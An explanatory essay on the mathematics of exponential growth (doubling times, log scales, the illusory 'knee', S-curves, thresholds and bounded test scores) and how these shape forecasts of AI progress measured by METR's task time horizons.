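# Why exponential growth feels slow, and how that shapes expectations about AI progress

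## What constant percentage growth means

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so, for a while, do bacteria in fresh broth and infections in a population with no immunity. The amount added in each period is a fixed proportion of the current total, so it increases as the total does. The term is common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because some measures of what AI systems can do have risen by a roughly steady percentage for years. Some people who follow the field think AI keeps surprising the public because progress is exponential but most people expect linear growth, so their expectations lag behind events. This explanation combines school mathematics with claims about psychology and the record of forecasts, and a fair amount of the confusion about it starts with the mathematics.

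### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity's growth rate is its change over a period divided by its level at the start, expressed as a percentage. A town that goes from 1,000 people to 1,100 in a year has grown 10%. If it keeps growing 10% a year, it adds 110 people the next year, because it now starts from 1,100, and 121 the year after that. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Under linear growth the town would add 100 people every year, and its growth rate would fall from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3% and keep falling.

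Write r for the growth rate as a decimal (so 10% is 0.10) and x₀ for the starting level. Each period multiplies the quantity by 1 + r, so after t periods it stands at

x(t) = x₀(1 + r)ᵗ

Growth is exponential when the growth rate r is the same in every period, whether r is large or small. The value of r depends on the length of the period. Growth of 2% a month comes to 26.8% a year, not 24%, because each month's 2% applies to a total that includes the growth from earlier months.

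Percentages are hard to picture over long stretches, and so people often quote the doubling time instead, meaning the time the quantity takes to double. To find it, set (1 + r)ᵀ equal to 2 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

When a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, its doubling time doesn't depend on its starting level. Growing from 1 to 2 takes as long as growing from one million to two million.

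When r is small, ln(1 + r) is very nearly r, and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. This shortcut is called the rule of 70. At 7% a year it gives ten years, while the exact answer is 10.2. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, prefers 72, which divides more easily and is almost exact at 8%. He also gives the rule of thumb that ten doublings make a quantity about 1,000 times larger (1,024, to be exact). Twenty doublings therefore make it about a million times larger.

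The rule of 70 is very inaccurate at high growth rates. Something that grows 100% a year doubles in one year, but the rule gives 0.7 years. Some growth rates in the AI literature are several hundred per cent a year, and calculating doubling times for those requires the exact formula.

### Exponential does not mean fast

An economy that grows 2% every year is growing exponentially, even though it takes 35 years to double and "exponential" has come to mean "very fast" in everyday speech. If this economy starts at 100, it reaches 121.9 after ten years, while one that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year reaches 120. With ordinary noise in the statistics, nobody could tell from those ten years which economy was growing exponentially. After 35 years they stand at 200 and 170, and the difference is clear.

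Exponential growth is one of several kinds of growth in which the additions keep getting bigger. The four quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after one period.

| Period | Linear (adds 1 each time) | Quadratic (adds 1, 3, 5, 7 …) | Exponential (grows 100% each time) | Superexponential (grows 100%, 200%, 300% …) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
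| 3 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 26 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

In quadratic growth, the amount added each period rises by a fixed step, here two. The quadratic column stays ahead of the exponential one through period 4, even though the exponential quantity doubles every period. Exponential growth eventually overtakes quadratic growth however low its rate, but at a low rate this can take a long time. A quantity that started at 1 and grew 2% per period would trail the quadratic column for about 650 periods.

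Growth is exponential only if the percentage increase holds steady, so bigger additions every year are not enough to establish it. In the quadratic column, the growth rate falls from 100% in the third period to 23% in the tenth.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Some versions reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 120 months, and the formula reaches infinity at the ten-year mark. No physical quantity can do that, so the curve must stop matching reality before then. The superexponential column in the table grows extremely fast, but its value is finite in every period.

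### How much the rate matters

Much of the argument about AI's rate of progress concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, mainly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore does not necessarily work for two hours.

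METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can manage has doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. Twelve months contain 12/7, or about 1.71, doublings, and 2 to the power 1.71 is about 3.3, which is a growth rate of 228% a year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. Their arithmetic is right, but "capable" is a stretch because the calculation is about task length. Whether a model that can manage tasks three times as long is three times as capable depends on what one wants it for.

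A shorter doubling time of 3.6 months falls between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. At that rate, a quantity doubles 3.33 times a year and grows about tenfold. The table compares both rates with two slower ones, the 2% economy and Moore's law. Under Moore's law, which O'Neill and colleagues use as a yardstick for AI, chipmakers fit twice as many transistors on a chip roughly every 24 months.

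| Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Factor after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% economy) | 2% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 41% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 228% | 3.3 | 35 | about 1,250 |
| 3.6 months | 908% | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

All four rows are exponential growth. The term covers everything from a slow-growing economy to a thousandfold rise in three years, so calling AI progress "exponential" conveys very little without a rate.

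The seven-month and 3.6-month rows also differ by more than most people would guess from the doubling times. Halving the doubling time fits twice as many doublings into the same period, which squares the growth factor instead of doubling it. For the same reason, a fairly narrow range of doubling times produces a wide range of outcomes. On its original set of tasks, METR gives a confidence interval for the doubling time of 162 to 223 days. Over three years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 30 at the slow end of that interval and 108 at the fast end.

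### Log scales

On an ordinary chart equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts. On a log scale (short for logarithmic) they stand for equal ratios, so the gap from 1 to 10 is the same height as the gap from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart. The reason is visible in the growth formula once one takes logarithms of both sides:

log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log(1 + r)

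This is the equation of a straight line in t, and its slope depends only on the growth rate. The 2% economy and the 3.6-month doubling both plot as straight lines, the first nearly flat and the second steep. On a log scale, linear growth flattens because its percentage rate is falling, and superexponential growth bends upward.

The newsletter Understanding AI reports three time horizons from METR's chart that illustrate the difference. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, could do tasks that take a person 40 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, could do tasks that take three hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do tasks that take twelve. On an ordinary axis, the second step, of nine hours, is almost four times as tall as the first, of two hours and twenty minutes, so progress seems to explode in early 2026. On a log scale, the steps are nearly the same height, since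 the first is a factor of 4.5 and the second a factor of 4. The climb still gets somewhat steeper, because the second step took six months and the first took eight. Both charts are accurate, but the ordinary one shows how many hours the models gained and the log one shows the proportional gain. People who argue about whether AI "took off" at some date are quite often looking at different axes.

### The argument about AI

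O'Neill and colleagues put the popular argument into a single paragraph. Exponential growth appears slow at first, they write, people tend to predict that change will follow a linear path, and so society risks underestimating how rapid and disruptive AI will be. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes much the same case with a doubling time of six months, which over a decade multiplies the length of tasks by a million. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has published the argument under the name "exponential blindness". Laid out in steps, it has four premises:

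1. AI improves at a constant percentage rate.
2. Such growth looks slow for a long time.
3. People extend it as a straight line.
4. So their forecasts come out too slow, and the effects surprise them.

The last of these is as much a conclusion as a premise. But it is also a claim about how forecasters' predictions compared with what happened, so one can check it against the record without settling the other items.

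The steps are incomplete without the growth rate. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and that horizon doubles every seven months. After a year it is 3.3 hours. A forecaster who expects the same 2.3-hour gain every year will predict 7.8 hours at the end of year three, but the true figure will be 35. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same method predicts 28 hours, and the true figure is about 1,000. For an economy growing 2% a year, however, a straight-line forecast will be off by only about 0.1% after three years. Thinking in straight lines is a serious error only when growth is fast or the forecast reaches far ahead. The rate also determines how long "a long time" is. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which is 350 years for the economy, a little under six years at seven months per doubling, and three years at 3.6 months.

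The premises can also be true or false independently. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* disputes the constant rate. It fits METR's data with an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, and estimates that growth has already begun to slow. If that is correct, straight-line forecasts of AI could turn out about right even if people are as bad at judging exponential growth as psychologists think. If the growth rate is instead rising, even a forecaster who handles exponential growth perfectly will predict too little progress by assuming a constant rate.

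People can also forecast slow progress for other reasons. A forecaster may read the trend correctly but expect it to break because the money or the computer chips will run out. Someone can predict capability accurately to the month and still misjudge its effects, which depend on how quickly firms and governments put the technology to use. And a person who does badly on exponential growth in a psychologist's questionnaire may do well on AI if they work from a log chart, where an exponential trend is a straight line and the habit of extending trends in straight lines gives the right answer.

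## Why there is no turning point on the curve

Popular accounts of exponential growth usually describe a long flat stretch, then a bend called the knee, then a near-vertical climb. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, defines the knee as "the stage at which the pattern begins to appear explosive". The climb is real, but the bend comes from how someone drew the chart, and it moves when they redraw it.

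### Moving along the curve only rescales it

Take the growth formula from before, x(t) = x₀(1 + r)ᵗ, and look s periods further on:

x(t + s) = x₀(1 + r)ᵗ⁺ˢ = (1 + r)ˢ · x(t)

Any stretch of an exponential curve is an earlier stretch of the same length multiplied by a fixed number, (1 + r)ˢ, where r is the growth rate per period and s is the number of periods between the two. If a quantity doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years. The curve for 2026 to 2028 is therefore the curve for 2024 to 2026 with every number on the vertical axis multiplied by about 11. Without the axis labels, the two charts would look identical. Mathematicians call such a curve self-similar. An exponential has no turning point because no part of it behaves differently from the rest.

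The knee appears because an ordinary chart has a top. If the right-hand edge is today and the top is today's level, the curve stood at half the chart's height one doubling time ago, a quarter two doubling times ago, and 1/2ᵈ of the height d doubling times ago. It was below a tenth of the height until about 3.3 doubling times ago, when 2ᵈ = 10.

| Doublings before the right edge | Share of chart height | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | 2% economy |
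|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 months ago | 3.6 months ago | 35 years ago |
| 2 | 25% | 14 months ago | 7 months ago | 70 years ago |
| 3.3 | 10% | 23 months ago | 12 months ago | 116 years ago |
| 5 | 3% | 35 months ago | 18 months ago | 175 years ago |
| 10 | 0.1% | 70 months ago | 36 months ago | 350 years ago |

Wherever the chart ends, the part of the curve more than 3.3 doublings before that point lies in the bottom tenth of the chart, where it looks nearly flat.

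Another definition puts the knee where the drawn line bends most sharply. On a square chart, that point is 3.3 doublings before the right edge if the chart covers ten doublings, and 4.3 if it covers twenty, so even this definition depends on how much history the chart includes. A ten-year chart of the 2% economy is too short to contain a knee.

In METR's estimates, the apparent turning point moves as newer models are added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of roughly six minutes, a tenth of that. On a chart that ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progress therefore seems to take off in the middle of 2024. A chart drawn a year later ends with Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, and a tenth of its height is 72 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now lies near the bottom with the earlier models,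 and progress seems to take off in the spring of 2025.

This matters because people have tried to date the knee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that Moore's law and many other technological trends were approaching theirs. Modis replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the supposed knee is just part of a straight line on a log scale, and that on an ordinary scale the abrupt rise moves further into the future as the vertical axis is extended to higher values.

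Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to agree with Modis on this point. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. At a seven-month doubling time, the level two years ago was an eleventh of today's, and the level two years from now will be eleven times today's. On a chart tall enough to show the next two years, everything up to today lies in the bottom tenth. The same would be true at any other date on the curve.

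### The chessboard

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) opens with an old story about the invention of chess, in a version that A. A. Macdonell published in 1898. A king, delighted with the game, offers its inventor any reward. The inventor asks for one grain of corn on the first square, two on the second, and so on, doubling up to the sixty-fourth. The total is a twenty-digit number of grains, more than all the corn in the world.

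To see how much of that total is on the last square, add up the other 63. Call their sum S, write it out, and write out its double underneath:

S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁶²

2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2⁶² + 2⁶³

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves S = 2⁶³ − 1. The last square holds 2⁶³ grains, about nine quintillion, which is one more than all the other squares put together.

O'Neill and colleagues use this property to explain why exponential growth seems slow and then explosive. But the property holds all along the board, so it can't explain a change. The second square already has more grains than the first, two to one, and the fourth has more than the first three combined, eight to seven.

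The size of the pile relative to the world's supply of wheat does change along the board. The first 32 squares take about 279 tonnes, which a king could probably find. The whole board takes about 1.2 trillion tonnes, more than 1,400 times a recent year's world harvest. Kurzweil coined the phrase "the second half of the chessboard" for the stage at which an exponential starts to matter economically. But the second half repeats the first with every number multiplied by 2³². If grains of wheat were a thousand times lighter, the king would run short ten squares later.

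At every point on an exponential curve, most of the growth so far is recent. Half of today's level was added in the last doubling time, and nine tenths in the last 3.3 doubling times. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a journalist could truthfully write every year that 90% of the progress had happened in the past year.

### What someone living on the curve notices

Whether growth feels fast depends on what people compare the latest system with. In the earlier example, a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It grows by 2.3 hours in the first year and 25 in the third, so progress measured in hours speeds up, but each year's horizon is still 3.3 times the previous year's. A user who has come to expect a 3.3-fold improvement every year may not feel any progress when it arrives. The popular account of growth as slow at first and then explosive describes only the gain in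 hours.

There is some reason to think that people pay attention to ratios. Under Weber's law, a rule of thumb in the psychology of perception, the smallest change a person can notice is a roughly fixed fraction of what is already there, so a heavier load needs a bigger addition before anyone feels it. Kevin Kenny made a similar point about computers in a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on Princeton's CITP blog. A clerk might take a minute over a ledger entry, so a punched-card machine that could do perhaps a hundred in a second was a huge change. Another hundred operations a second would be unnoticeable on a machine that does billions. Kenny wrote that, to someone who perceives proportions, an exponential looks the same from every point on it.

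This is only an analogy, since the usefulness of software isn't a sensation like weight or brightness. If it holds, it counts against the popular account, because people who noticed only ratios would experience exponential growth as steady rather than explosive.

The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can) disputes that AI is on a fast exponential. It describes GPT-4 as a moderate improvement on GPT-3.5, and o3-mini as another moderate improvement on GPT-4. But exponential growth looks like a series of similar-sized steps to anyone who judges by ratios, so the observation isn't evidence against it. It isn't much evidence for it either without some idea of how large "moderate" is. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the time horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4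 to 121 minutes for o3, the larger counterpart of o3-mini, which is an increase by a factor of about 35.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the available measures can't settle such disagreements. Calling a release a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter", and AI capability has no such scale.

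An AI time horizon can grow by a constant percentage even when the skill behind it does not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the start of 2025, so some of the doublings in those years probably took less improvement than later ones.

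The third comparison, with a standard that keeps rising, is the hardest to measure. Altman describes people being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then very quickly wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". This is the impression of someone who sells the product, but other observers have noticed something similar. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that OpenAI's o3 shocked people when it was demonstrated in December 2024, because its benchmark results were well beyond what they had anticipated. The release was slow to come and underwhelming by comparison, since people were by then judging o3 against the hopes its demonstration had raised.

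### How big each release looks

The size of the steps also depends on how often companies release models. If the doubling time is T and the gap between releases is g, each release multiplies the time horizon by 2 to the power g/T. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Claude Opus 4.5. At that interval, each release lengthens the time horizon by 28% if the doubling time is seven months, and by 62% if it is 3.6 months.

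| Months between releases | Factor per release, 7-month doubling | Factor per release, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 33 | 26 | 575 |

An improvement of 28% means that a model can manage tasks of an hour and 17 minutes where its predecessor managed an hour. Many users wouldn't notice the difference, even though five such releases in a row more than triple the time horizon. The last row of the table covers the 33 months between GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Wildeford remembers GPT-4 as a major advance, with its success on a bar exam and its usefulness in programming, and writes that it has been harder to shock the world since. Some of that difference may be due to the timing of releases, because 33 months of steady growth will look like a leap if it all arrives in one release.

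In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, perhaps by half, but had involved no "very large jumps". These judgements are compatible because, with a release every 2.5 months, shortening the doubling time from 210 to 135 days raises the improvement per release from 29% to 48%. Greenblatt also allowed that the whole speed-up might have been a one-off bump when o3 came out.

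GPT-5, the release that prompted the post, was an ordinary step by this measure. METR estimated at the time that o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and that GPT-5, released just under four months later, had one of 138 minutes. That is a rise of 47%, compared with 49% on the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. Even so, one commenter on the post observed that many people now expected advanced AI to take longer, because OpenAI had delivered an iterative update rather than a revolutionary one. METR later re-estimated the time horizons on a larger set of tasks, at 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a rise of 77%.

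Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress that year was faster than usual but fell short of that, so Greenblatt cut the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. For the next year or two, Greenblatt predicted that progress would "feel relatively steady", with the time horizon doubling about every 170 days. At that rate it more than quadruples every year, but progress can still be called steady because the doubling time stays the same.

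Claude Opus 4.6 then looked like a large jump. Its estimated time horizon was about twelve hours and its predecessor's was about five, a factor of 2.4, where even a 3.6-month doubling time predicts 1.62. But the 95% confidence interval that Cotra reports runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Gains of 28% and 62% on five hours would give 6.4 and 8.1 hours, both within that interval. With that much uncertainty, we can't tell from a single release whether growth was faster or the measurement happened to come out high, let alone locate a bend in the curve. The problem has persisted as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

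### Curves that do have a special point

Some kinds of growth really do have a turning point. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has this formula, in which M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the quantity reaches half of it, and α sets the steepness:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential. The amount added per period rises until t₀, the inflection point, and falls afterwards. Changing the chart's vertical scale does not change the date of this point. The percentage growth rate starts falling much earlier. When the quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, its growth rate is α(1 − p), so the rate is down by a tenth at 10% of the ceiling and by half at the inflection point.

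An observer may not notice for some time that growth is following an S-curve rather than an exponential. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, an exponential that started out alongside it is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, and Modis regards this as the point where people can no longer confuse the two. With real data, the two can take longer to distinguish. In Modis's own example, cumulative oil production in the United States, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve from 1859 until 1951, when production had reached around 20% of the fitted ceiling.

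Modis also defends the idea of a knee by redefining it as the moment when growth begins to have a very serious impact on society. In three examples (oil, transistors and world population), that moment falls between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which would leave room for growth by a factor of 7 to 14. Modis admits that the definition is subjective. The argument for a lower limit is also weak, because it relies on comparing a young technology to a tree seedling, which is easy to trample until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. But an epidemic can fill the hospitals when it has infected only 2% of the people it will eventually reach. The moment when growth starts to matter depends on outside limits such as hospital capacity, so it can't be determined from the shape of the curve.

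Hyperbolic growth is one of the superexponential kinds whose formula reaches infinity at a fixed date. If b is that date,

x(t) = C / (b − t)

and the quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. Ten years before b, the next doubling takes five years, the one after that takes two and a half, and the one after that takes fifteen months. Changing the vertical scale changes C and leaves b where it was, even on a log scale.

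Felten calls growth that reaches infinity at a finite date a literal singularity, and knows of no theoretical reason to expect one in machine intelligence. Felten writes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, noting that the growth rate of the human population had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, and Modis fits an S-curve to the human population from 1900 to 2009. A quantity can follow a hyperbola for a long stretch of history and leave it well before the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. METR compared exponential and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

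## Why steady growth can seem to do nothing until it crosses a threshold

In a French children's riddle, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond in 30 days. The puzzle is to work out when it covers half the pond, and the answer is day 29. It covers only about 3% on day 25 and about 0.1% on day 20, so anyone who walks past in the first few weeks sees hardly anything growing there.

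*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), by the physicist Albert Bartlett, illustrates the puzzle with bacteria that double every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and 3% full at 11:55, five doublings before the end. Bartlett asks when an average bacterium would realise that space was running out, and replies that there is no unique answer. Someone had written to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that population growth was no problem there because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. The developed land was therefore a sixteenth of the total, the same fraction of the bottle that is full at 11:56.

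Bartlett had been giving talks on this arithmetic since 1969, when student interest in the environment made him realize that neither he nor the students had a good understanding of what steady growth implies.

The full pond and the full bottle are thresholds, levels at which a growing quantity starts to matter to an observer. Noon is special only because a bottle of that size fills then, so smooth growth can produce a sudden event.

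### How long the wait is

Call the threshold K, the present level x₀ and the doubling time T. After n doublings the quantity stands at x₀ · 2ⁿ, so it reaches the threshold when

x₀ · 2ⁿ = K

Dividing by x₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 (log₂ of a number is how many times one has to double 1 to get there) gives n = log₂(K / x₀). Each doubling takes T, so

waiting time = T · log₂(K / x₀)

If the time horizon starts at one hour, it must double about 7.4 times (log₂ 170) to reach a threshold of 170 hours, or about a month of work for a person. That takes 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 27 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

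If the true threshold is ten times higher than expected, the wait grows by T · log₂(10), or about 3.3 times the doubling time T. That is about 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and 12 months if it is 3.6 months. The delay is the same whether the original wait was one year or ten. In Bartlett's example, bacteria that double every minute are due to fill their bottle at noon. Finding three empty bottles at 11:59 quadruples their total space, but they fill all of it by 12:02.

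METR defended its forecasts in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by arguing that even if its absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reached a given capability would move by only around two years. The shift is that small because the growth is fast. For an economy growing 2% a year, a tenfold error in the threshold would move the date of reaching it by 116 years.

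An error in the doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the entire wait. When METR fitted its trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, the estimated date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. That is a larger shift than a tenfold measurement error would have caused.

A more recent case is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a threshold used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. They moved the date, revising T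 in the formula, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

The same arithmetic helps identify what people disagree about. Suppose two people accept a seven-month doubling time but expect AI to start mattering at dates 25 years apart. If they disagreed only about the threshold, one would have to set it about eight trillion times higher than the other. If the lower threshold is a one-hour task, the higher one is a task of more than 900 million years. Since nobody holds that view, the person with the later date must think that growth will slow or that the time horizon is the wrong measure.

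### Nobody knows the size of AI's bottle

Anyone who knew the doubling time and the capacity of the bottle could have worked out at 11:01 that it would be full at noon. *The AI Bottle*, an essay by Toback on a Duke University website, applies Bartlett's story to AI, although neither number is firmly established for AI. Toback writes that if AI is now at five minutes to twelve, the world still looks almost empty of superintelligence but is only a few doublings from saturation. Without knowing the capacity, however, we can't tell whether AI is at five minutes to twelve or half past eleven.

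The essay bases its doubling time on the computing power used to train the largest models. It gives a figure of 3.4 months and credits it to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. But the only work on the growth of computing power in its reference list is a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which is far too old to describe recent models. Even an up-to-date figure would be the wrong one to use, because computing power is an input, and how quickly companies increase it doesn't determine how quickly the resulting models improve.

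Another difficulty is that Toback uses the bottle to stand for two different things. In one passage it is the supply of training data and electricity, so a full bottle means that AI has run out of what it needs and progress slows. Elsewhere a full bottle means "total economic and cognitive displacement", with AI able to do the work that people do now. Bartlett could use a single bottle because the limit on the bacteria's growth was also the danger in his story. For AI, the limits on growth are separate from the level at which it displaces people, so if the data and electricity run out early enough, the displacement does not happen.

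If the bottle stands for human work, it has no single size, because METR expects a model's time horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. A gap of three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings. If every kind of work improved at the same rate, models would reach a given time horizon in the most advanced kind nearly six years before the least advanced with a seven-month doubling time, or three years before with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

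Having many thresholds can remove the surprise if they are spread out. If 100 kinds of task became worth giving to a machine at time horizons spaced evenly on a log scale between one hour and 1,000 hours, each doubling would bring about ten more within reach, and progress would look steady. If all 100 thresholds instead fell between 100 and 200 hours, the same growth from a one-hour horizon would bring none within reach for 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at seven months each, and then all 100 in the next seven months. The pond puzzle is surprising because it has only one threshold. Whether AI progress will be similarly surprising depends on how closely its thresholds are bunched, which nobody has measured.

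Even a single threshold is hard to place on METR's scale. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour time horizon, though as long as a workday, doesn't mark the point where AI can replace an employee. The eight hours are how long a task would take someone new to it, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee would get much more done in that time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

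If real work is ten times harder than a benchmark, AI needs 3.3 more doublings to handle it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside the two companies with the time horizons projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which are gaps of between five and five and a half doublings. If performance on real work followed the same curve as the benchmarks, it would be about three years behind at a seven-month doubling time and about a year and a half behind at 3.6 months.

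That delay could be longer than it sounds. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If real work doubles every 14 months while the benchmark doubles every seven, five doublings of real work take nearly six years, and the gap keeps widening. Naam's comparison covers only four months at one company, and its benchmark figures are projected rather than measured. But the claim that a tenfold error hardly matters assumes that the quantity one cares about grows as fast as the one on the chart, and Naam's figures give some reason to doubt that.

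### Test scores have a floor and a ceiling

Someone with a good ruler could follow a lily pad's growth from the start, but with AI, the measurements can hide the growth. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a bounded score like this can't show whether growth is exponential, while a time horizon can keep rising without limit.

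METR links the two with a success curve, which gives the probability p that a model completes a task:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When the task is as long as the time horizon, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

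The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the time horizon doubles the odds of success, and the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). A model with a one-minute horizon then has a 1 in 481 chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

The probability is an average over tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that scores 50% is therefore closer to one that reliably completes half the tasks than to one with an even chance on each.

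We can follow the score on a benchmark of only eight-hour tasks as the time horizon doubles steadily from one minute.

| Doublings | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Time horizon | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5 | 35 | 18 | 32 minutes | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 70 | 36 | 17 hours | 68% | 61% |
| 15 | 105 | 54 | 546 hours | 99% | 93% |

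With β at 1, the first five doublings raise the score by six percentage points. If each doubling takes seven months, the benchmark appears hopeless for nearly three years. The next five doublings raise the score by 62 points, and the five after that can add only 31, most of them in the first two doublings. Someone who followed only the score would report stagnation, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, even though the time horizon grew at the same percentage rate throughout.

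Because exponential growth in the time horizon h makes ln h rise in a straight line, the score follows a logistic S-curve. Its ceiling is 100%, and its inflection point comes when the time horizon equals the length of the tasks. The benchmark's designers therefore determine when the leap comes by choosing the task length. If they had chosen one-hour tasks, it would have come three doublings earlier, which is 21 months at seven months per doubling. A plateau near the top also doesn't show whether the model has stopped improving, since no score can exceed 100%.

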